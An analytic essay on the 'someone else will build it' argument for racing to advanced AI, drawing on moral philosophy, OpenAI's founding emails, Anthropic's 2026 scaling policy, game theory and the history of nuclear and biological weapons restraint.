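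A company makes a difference if it builds a system sooner than someone else would have. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week when her replacement would have saved nine. She makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, a company that finishes a system in 2030 when its closest rival would have finished in 2031 has brought the system forward by a year. Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk from AI, so "about the same time" has to mean within a few months. Companies often don't know how far behind their rivals are.

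Founders seem to feel the premise about worse results more strongly than the argument's other premises. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In September 2017, two of his co-founders at OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that they shared this fear, but that the company structure he was negotiating could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They had helped set up OpenAI less than two years earlier to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, and now they worried that a fellow founder might be the wrong person to control it. Every new company can sincerely believe that it is more careful than the rest, but most of them must be wrong.

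The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* also contains good evidence against the premise that joining in doesn't speed anyone up. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that he had just heard DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising all their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. By September 2016, Microsoft was offering OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

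OpenAI brought new money and computing power into the field and gave its rivals a reason to spend more, although Altman's report about DeepMind is hearsay and higher pay doesn't by itself produce better models. OpenAI also led to more competitors, as its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and Musk founded xAI in 2023. If each builder independently has a 10% chance of success per year, going from one builder to four raises the chance that somebody succeeds within five years from 41% to 88%. That exaggerates the effect, because some of these people would otherwise have worked at Google. But a founder who joins a race because it is already under way can't assume that joining will leave its size unchanged.

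### From "it makes no difference" to "I may"

Even if all four premises were true for some company, whether it may build advanced AI would be a moral question, one that philosophers have discussed for other kinds of work. Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't.

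Glover observes that employers can always find somebody to work as a hired killer or a torturer too. Anyone who accepts the scientist's excuse therefore has to explain why it doesn't excuse almost everything. This is awkward for Glover himself, because he defends the consequentialist view that acts should be judged by their results. He concedes that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he tries to show that such acts are rarer than people think.

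One of Glover's arguments concerns harms that come in degrees. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they have moral qualms, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which comes to one lunch. He contrasts this with an election, where a vote that doesn't change the winner may have no effect on the result.

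Building advanced AI resembles both cases. Whether a first system exists is like the election, because one successful developer is enough and the others add nothing. How much time people have to prepare is like the beans. If ten companies each bring the system forward by a month, together they remove ten months in which researchers could have made it safer, though no company removes enough for anyone to notice. So a company can be partly responsible for the lost time even if another company would have built the first system without it.

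Glover also tells his scientist to count side effects. A scientist who refuses could do more useful research elsewhere. His refusal may make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small acts can also set off what Glover calls a spiral. When a few people stop buying a currency, confidence falls, so more people stop buying it, and so on. Glover admits that side effects won't always be decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer may do more good by accepting.

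Many people would say the scientist should refuse even then. The best-known example supporting their view is Bernard Williams's, abridged in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

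A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job. Williams objects that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He adds that it asks George to treat his deepest commitments as just another factor to weigh. Glover replies that someone who refuses on these grounds may be putting his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. He thinks people easily confuse admiring a person's character with agreeing that he chose rightly.

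MacAskill accepts that Williams may be right about George but thinks few careers are like his. In his view, someone with no prior commitment against an industry doesn't betray herself by joining it. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

Schindler is a poor model for an AI company because he reduced harm by being inefficient. George, too, would reduce harm by being worse at the job than the keener man. A frontier developer that wants influence has to be about as good at building AI as its rivals, so it can't help by being slow. It has to show that its greater care outweighs whatever it adds to the speed of AI development. Its side effects also matter more than George's, because other companies watch what a frontier developer does and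 often copy it, while Williams thought George too obscure to set a precedent.

### From "I may" to "I must"

If the outcome is the same whether or not a company builds advanced AI, the company is at most permitted to build it. It has no duty to, since staying out would be just as good. To conclude that "we must build it", the company has to argue that its participation makes the outcome better. It is then claiming that its participation doesn't affect whether or when advanced AI arrives, but greatly affects how well things go.

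These claims are compatible, but they need separate evidence. Evidence that a company's rivals are close behind supports the claim about timing, but it doesn't show that the company is safer than they are or that being first would let it make them safer. A rival that comes second can still release a dangerous model, so being first helps only if the winner can use its lead, for instance to share safety methods, slow down or persuade governments to regulate.

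### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has come closer than most companies to writing this reasoning into policy. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became dangerous enough to need safeguards it couldn't yet provide. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

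The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

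The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do in any case | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing protections | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
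| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against well-resourced attackers |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Log and analyse its internal AI development, attempt ambitious security projects and publish reports with outside review | Show that even leading states and the company's own insiders could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

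In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy no longer worked. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the company had a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company could not meet some of the stricter requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls its highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

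Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless. Anthropic expects that situation, and it is also the one in which a promise to delay would hurt the company most.

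The policy includes a check on the replaceability argument. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high but wants to go ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning is a major factor, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision.

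In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, defend the change with reservations. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to think that honesty about the company's constraints was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also point out that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, and that the old promise had an exception. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. The old promise had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could have triggered a pause.

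Williams and Freund worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. A report that describes high risks and then justifies release is unlikely to alarm anyone as much. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

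The policy's history is evidence that one company's behaviour affects the others. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. Williams and Freund fear that some will now use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Glover would recognise this as a possible spiral, which could lead companies to either strengthen their commitments or weaken them. Anthropic can't easily take credit for prompting other companies to adopt frameworks and also say that dropping a promise makes no difference.

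### "If America doesn't, China will"

Politicians and executives make the same argument about countries. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The argument depends on the same four premises, with China in place of Google.

The US and Chinese governments may not be racing towards the same thing. In *Winning the Race*, its AI plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan a month later. Its targets concern how widely people and businesses use AI, with devices and software agents reaching over 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.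 A country could achieve either goal without building superintelligence first.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of the Chinese leadership racing to build AGI or superintelligence. He said that Americans who insisted China was racing could provoke it to do so, and that they were already making regulation and cooperation harder.

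His critique is strongest against people who speak as if China's intentions were known, but it doesn't show that China would stay out. Published plans may omit secret projects, and both plans are from 2025, so either government may since have changed its aims. Chinese companies also have their own aims. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that his company's goal is AGI. If a Chinese company came close to building it, the government could quickly take an interest.

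American progress may also encourage Chinese efforts. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat leading players of the board game Go, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee called its victories China's "Sputnik moment". The State Council published a national AI strategy in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Work on the strategy must have begun before that match, so Lee may exaggerate the effect of AlphaGo's victories. But the Chinese government would find a large American programme to reach AGI much harder to ignore than those victories.

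The premise that a Chinese victory would be worse depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. Someone who expects any builder to lose control of superintelligence has much less reason to care which country builds it.

The US government kept its export controls on Anthropic's models in place for 18 days in June 2026, so officials evidently thought some delay was acceptable. The two governments also held talks about AI that year, which would be pointless if neither could influence the other.

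### Two games

Whether a rival's choice should make someone race depends on what each side gains or loses, which a simple game can illustrate. Suppose two developers, or two countries, each choose whether to stop or race without knowing what the other will choose. Each number is a measure of how good an outcome is for the side that is choosing.

| | The other side stops | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
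| **You stop** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 5 | 1 |

If the other side stops, you get 5 by racing and 3 by stopping. If the other side races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. Racing gives you more in both cases, so two self-interested players will both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A forecast of what the other side will do can't change the result, since racing is better either way.

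Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it builds. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Stopping is now best if the other side stops (3 against 2), but racing is still best if the other side races (1 against 0). Your best choice depends on the probability, q, that the other side will stop.

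- Stopping is worth 3q on average.
- Racing is worth 2q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + q.

Stopping is therefore better when 3q is greater than 1 + q, which is true when q is greater than one half. At a 60% chance that the other side will stop, stopping is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40%, stopping is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4.

Suppose each side thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will stop, which is high enough that both would stop. Then a respected forecaster announces that the race is inevitable, and each side lowers its estimate to 40%. Both now race, and the forecast comes true, even though neither the technology nor either side's preferences have changed. A believable forecast that both sides would stop could have had the opposite effect.

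The result depends on the value of racing alone. If it rises from 2 to 2.5, each side should stop only if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will. At 3 or more, stopping isn't the better choice even with complete trust. More players also make trust harder. With eight developers, if a single racer is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone who stops, each developer needs a better than even chance that all seven others will stop. If they decide independently, each of the seven has to be about 91% likely to stop.

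People who disagree about racing may therefore disagree about which game they are in. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards makes sense in a stag hunt, because the company expects to be content with caution if everyone else is cautious. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that cared only about its own payoff would break that promise as soon as its rivals slowed down. But Anthropic asks for strong evidence about all its competitors, a much higher bar than one half. If every company set the same bar and waited for the others, they could all race even though all would prefer to stop.

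Real developers can also talk, watch one another and change their minds, and governments can alter the payoffs. A large enough fine for racing when the other side has stopped would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and inspections could make each side more confident that the other had stopped.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts and the German bomb

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. In his example, a sound bank fails because customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The forecast of a race in the stag hunt works the same way, since it was false until both sides believed it.

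The Manhattan Project is a useful test of this argument, especially since Altman took it as his model. The United States began work on an atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Houghton, in a University of Maryland dissertation on scientific intelligence, writes that the Americans believed the German project was well ahead of theirs. But by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built the industry that a bomb required.

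The Allies sent the Alsos mission into Europe to find out how far Germany had got with atomic weapons. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, recalled that papers captured in Strasbourg in November 1944 proved that Germany had no such weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his remark that this was eight months before the first American test. The American bomb project continued, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

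Germany never built an atomic bomb, so the forecast that alarmed the scientists did not come true. But the vaguer forecast that somebody would soon build one did, partly because people believed the forecast about Germany. When a forecast doesn't specify who will build something, people who fear it can make it come true by building the thing themselves.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, said in 1989 that he had worked on the bomb only because he feared the Germans (*Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). During 1944 he saw what a huge effort the bomb required of the Americans and began to doubt that Germany could match it. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he heard late that year that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed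 for Britain on Christmas Eve. The museum describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

*Rotblat Account* tries to explain why others with the same original motive had stayed. The most common reason they gave Rotblat was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others were afraid of harming their careers. He believed most of the scientists weren't troubled by moral scruples. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down some 40 years later and didn't claim to quote Groves exactly.

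Fear of Germany is probably a better explanation for why the Manhattan Project started when it did than for why it was finished. By late 1944, the project had a staff, a budget and new purposes, and one scientist left because its original reason no longer held. A company that starts building AI out of fear of a rival might find it just as hard to stop if the fear proved unfounded.

Fear of a rival is sometimes justified. Houghton notes that the American intelligence services that correctly judged the German programme in 1944 later misjudged the Soviet one by almost four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, well before they expected.

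### Whether forecasts have changed what AI developers do

The clearest evidence about AI comes from what developers wrote at the time. Altman said he was proposing a new laboratory because AI was almost certain to be built. In a February 2016 email, Musk, who feared DeepMind, estimated that its chance of creating "a deep mind" within two to three years might not pass 50% but would probably pass 10%. He told his colleagues to redouble their recruiting and to work with "a high sense of urgency". Three days later, he agreed to raise pay offers, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He also wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That may be sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, they will all move faster than the facts justify.

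In a more recent case, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, partly because it expected a situation that had not yet arisen. If its rivals take this as a sign that nobody will pause, they have less reason to pause themselves, which would help bring that situation about.

These documents show that people gave forecasts as one of their reasons, and that in Musk's case a forecast and a decision came close together. They don't show that anyone would have acted differently without the forecast. Altman and Musk may have wanted to build AI anyway, and talk of an unstoppable rival helps attract money and staff. Many Los Alamos scientists who had named Germany as their motive kept working once Germany was out of the race, which is a reason not to take such explanations at face value.

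A better test is what developers do when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's February policy covers one such case, committing the company to delay as needed if it finds itself clearly ahead.

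## What counts as deliberate restraint, and the record on weapons

Anyone who predicts that somebody will build a dangerous technology assumes that at least one of those able to build it won't hold back. With weapons this assumption is often reasonable, because governments want them badly and distrust one another. But some governments have given up weapons that they could have built or had already built. Others seemed to hold back but had actually failed, lost interest or carried on in secret.

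### Three conditions

Restraint is deliberate when actors who could pursue a technology decide to delay, limit or abandon it for reasons other than its failure to work or make money.

1. The actor could have gone on.
2. The actor had a reason to go on.
3. The actor chose not to.

Germany's wartime bomb project doesn't meet the first condition, at least as its officials saw things, because they didn't expect a bomb to succeed.

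Other weapons went unbuilt because nobody much wanted them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists it among technologies that people abandoned or never pursued. But it is hard to see a military use for such a bomb, so not building it may have taken little restraint.

The third condition excludes programmes that an enemy destroyed. Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Whatever the attacks achieved, neither government was restraining itself. The condition also excludes cases where a government announces it has stopped and then carries on in secret. These cases are the hardest to identify, because from outside they can look like genuine restraint for decades.

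Maas warns of the opposite mistake. When a state gives up a promising weapon because of its risks, people may later assume that the weapon could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. The best protection against both mistakes is evidence from the time, such as what engineers thought they could build and what generals asked for.

Cost is the hardest reason to classify. A government that calls a weapon too expensive may mean that the weapon isn't worth having at any likely price. It may also mean that it would rather spend the money on something else, which is closer to a deliberate choice.

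### Delay, abandonment and limits

Restraint comes in several kinds, and each leaves something in place.

| Kind | What the actor does | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Puts off building the technology | Sweden's nuclear weapons, 1958–1968 | The option of building it later |
| Abandonment | Ends a programme or destroys what it has made | South Africa's nuclear weapons, 1989–1991 | The knowledge of how to make it |
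| Limit on use | Keeps the technology but gives up some uses | The 1925 Geneva Protocol against using chemical and biological weapons in war | The weapons |
| Limit on spread | Agrees that no further actors will acquire it | The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | The arsenals of those who already have it |

Maas reserves the word "restraint" for decisions to withhold a technology indefinitely, which leaves out delays. A definition that includes delays is more useful for testing claims of inevitability, because a twenty-year delay would refute a forecast that a technology will be built within ten years.

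### Kennedy's warning

In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, President Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which as many as 25 nations had nuclear weapons.

Kennedy's "we" is unusually easy to identify. He was answering a question about negotiations for a nuclear test ban, and he then named the parties as "the Soviet Union and the United States", which were arguing over whether to allow seven inspections or three. He also said that two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve any treaty.

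By 1975 there were six or seven nuclear powers, depending on whether one counts India, which had exploded a device but had no arsenal. There are nine today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Swedish institute's yearbook on armaments. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had nuclear weapons when Kennedy spoke. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea got them later. No other country has acquired them since North Korea's first test in 2006.

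Kennedy was describing what might happen without an agreement, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. He got a partial agreement. In August 1963 the American, Soviet and British governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept testing underground, and France and China refused to sign.

The difference between 25 and 9 also exaggerates restraint, since some of the countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one. A better starting point is the number of governments that undertook or considered a weapons programme. Maas puts this at roughly 31 to 38 and says most abandoned their programmes. If that count includes all nine of today's nuclear states, 71% to 76% of those governments have no bomb now. They stopped for very different reasons, as Sweden and South Africa illustrate.

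### Sweden puts off a decision

Sweden had uranium and good engineers, and it faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic Sea. Its defence research institute began studying atomic bombs in 1945, soon after Hiroshima. In 1954 the head of the armed forces, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for them, and military planners later had in mind about 100 small bombs for use against an invasion. The engineers planned to run reactors on Swedish uranium and extract plutonium from the used fuel. In the late 1950s American intelligence officers thought Sweden could have a bomb within a few years if its government gave the order.

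Tage Erlander, Sweden's Social Democratic prime minister, never approved building a bomb. He initially favoured it, but his foreign minister, Östen Undén, was against it, and in 1956 the party's women's federation opposed it too. A firm answer either way could have split the party. In 1958 the government refused to fund work on designing a bomb and paid only for research into protection against nuclear attack, which the institute's scientists interpreted broadly. Sweden's official policy was to keep open the choice of whether to build one.

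Erlander probably cared more about holding his party together than about any principle of disarmament, but the delay gave the bomb's opponents time. Public opinion turned against the bomb, and officers began to see that it would take money from aircraft, ships and tanks.

The US government also discouraged Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1960 it decided not to help Sweden acquire them. It also offered enriched uranium and reactor technology on good terms, for peaceful use only, which made reactors running on Swedish uranium look expensive. Sweden was officially neutral and had no promise of protection, but its officers had secret arrangements with NATO members and expected American help in a war. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and closed down what was left of its weapons research in the early 1970s.

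Sweden meets the first two conditions fairly well, although nobody can be sure because it never finished a bomb. The third is less clear because money was one of the reasons it stopped. But Sweden could have afforded a bomb by giving up some aircraft, so its government seems to have chosen not to build one.

### South Africa takes its bombs apart

South Africa got much further with far less discussion. In the early 1970s, John Vorster's government approved research on nuclear explosives, supposedly for mining and construction. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet, American and French governments pressured Vorster, who cancelled the test but continued the programme. Under his successor, P. W. Botha, engineers secretly built six bombs and began a seventh.

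F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989. Within months, he and a few ministers and officials decided to end the country's nuclear weapons programme. Engineers took the bombs apart, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk first told parliament about the bombs in March 1993.

De Klerk said that South Africa no longer needed its nuclear weapons. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. The bombs also made it harder to end the country's isolation, although foreign governments had imposed most of their sanctions because of apartheid. Critics suspect that the white government didn't want to leave the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. The timing fits both explanations, and de Klerk may have had both reasons.

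If de Klerk's explanation is right, South Africa is a weaker example of restraint, because giving up a weapon is easier once the threat has gone. But Britain and France lost their main enemy at about the same time and kept their nuclear weapons.

Sweden and South Africa both ended up without nuclear weapons, but they made the decision in nearly opposite ways. So many people in Sweden had a say that nobody could get the bomb approved. In South Africa, a new president could reverse the policy within months because few others had a say, and a different president could just as easily have kept the bombs. Most South Africans had no vote in 1989 and did not know the bombs existed, so even "South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons" credits a whole country with the decision of a small group.

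### What the treaty, the inspectors and the allies did

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, treats countries unequally. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members can share in civilian nuclear technology. Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, calls this exchange the treaty's "grand bargain".

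The treaty probably did more to keep countries from changing their minds than to start their restraint. In Sweden, Erlander had already been putting off the bomb for ten years by the time the treaty existed. Many governments were in something like a stag hunt, content to do without a bomb as long as their neighbours did too, and a treaty that bound the neighbours made it safer to abstain. For de Klerk, joining was also a way to get credit abroad for bombs he had already decided to dismantle.

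Promises of this kind are more credible if somebody checks them. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find. In South Africa, they reviewed years of records from the enrichment plant to see whether the government had declared all its bomb-grade uranium, and found no sign that any was missing.

The same agency failed to discover the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programme until after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the materials and sites it declared, but Saddam Hussein's government ran the secret programme alongside them. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but each government can decide whether to accept it.

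Security guarantees addressed the motive for building a bomb. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had reasons to want one, but relied on an American promise of protection instead. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection. When South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, pursued a bomb in the 1970s, American officials warned him that the alliance was at stake, and he backed down. All three countries also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is difficult to say how much of their restraint came from the guarantees and how much from the treaty.

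None of this removed existing arsenals. The world had around 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 by 1986. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three now have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### Nuclear restraint in 2026

By January 2026 the world total had fallen to an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads, mainly because the United States and Russia had dismantled old ones faster than they deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number in military stockpiles has already risen by roughly 130 in a year, to about 9,745. China is expanding its arsenal fastest and now has around 620 warheads. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said the government would stop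 disclosing its size.

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, the world's two largest, expired in February 2026 and has no successor. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the two governments to do nothing drastic for six months. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Trump has long wanted the three countries to negotiate cuts together, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

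Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before they agreed on a complete test ban in 1996, and 188 states have now signed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The ban can't legally take effect until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, but most governments have behaved as if it were already in force. North Korea is the only state confirmed to have exploded a nuclear device this century.

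The US government now accuses China and Russia of carrying out very small tests. One accusation concerns a seismic event near China's former test site at Lop Nur in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, says the available data are inconclusive, and that nobody can demand a short-notice inspection of the site because the treaty isn't in force. In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. The visits might help settle such disputes, depending on which sites they covered.

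Trump has also threatened to resume American nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He first ordered the Department of War to do this in autumn 2025. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear weapons, not the Department of War. Some listeners thought he meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests, and his officials didn't clarify.

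Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have so far outlasted limits on the size of arsenals, but they may not continue to. In May 2026, the non-proliferation treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Germany and several other European countries want French and British nuclear protection in addition to the protection they get from the United States. If they come to doubt all three countries' promises to protect them, they will have a stronger motive to build their own bombs.

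"Humanity chose restraint" is therefore a poor summary of the nuclear record. A summary that names who decided might read, "Tage Erlander's government put off building a bomb until few Swedes wanted one. F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to take six bombs apart. Most other governments promised not to build any, some of them under American pressure or protection, while the leaders of nine states kept theirs."

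### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The United States had a working biological arsenal when President Nixon renounced it on 25 November 1969, so he wasn't covering up a technical failure. The programme had only just succeeded after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of a book by Ed Regis.

In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. He said the United States would give up biological weapons entirely and confine its research to defences such as immunisation. For chemical weapons, he announced only a limit on use, promising not to use them first but not offering to destroy them.

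Nixon also had reasons he left out. His speechwriter, William Safire, recalled him saying in private that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, which made biological ones unnecessary as a deterrent. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had been telling officials that germ weapons are cheap, so a country with a nuclear arsenal is better off if nobody develops them. The public was also uneasy. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near a site in Utah where the army was testing nerve gas, and many people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

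All this suggests that Nixon gave up something he didn't value highly. The second condition still holds, but only in part, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had wanted to keep the option of retaliating with biological weapons.

He could act quickly because he needed nobody's consent. The State Department's Office of the Historian calls the renunciation the president's "unilateral decision". Kissinger passed it on to the departments in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, a top-secret order that included an annual review of the remaining research. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and over three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile.

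A presidential order can't bind later presidents, though, and a treaty needs the Senate's approval. Nixon hoped that his announcement would lead senators to approve the Geneva Protocol and a new convention against biological weapons. They did not approve either until December 1974, after he had resigned.

Nixon announced his decision with the words "I have decided", but near the end of his speech he said that "Mankind already carries in its own hands too many of the seeds" of its destruction. In 1969, he and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, controlled most of the weapons that could cause that destruction.

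### The convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The negotiators had some reason to leave inspections out, because the Soviet government had resisted them for years and a factory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

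The Soviet government violated the convention from the start. In the early 1970s, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Brezhnev and the military to invest in weapons based on the new techniques of genetic engineering. The government set up an organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and secretly developed weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

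In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government raised its suspicions the following year but had no right to send inspectors. Western governments began to understand the size of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed.

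In a written statement reproduced in Dilemma X's *Remembering yesteryear* (2013), Nixon had assured Americans that the decision would not leave the country vulnerable to an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints", because the intelligence agencies would keep watching. The agencies did so, but for well over a decade they failed to see how much the Soviet Union was building.

The Soviet programme shows that a country can't count on rivals to follow its good example without further persuasion. But it doesn't show that Nixon was wrong to end the American one. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union never attacked it with biological weapons. A government without another deterrent would have taken a much larger risk by stopping.

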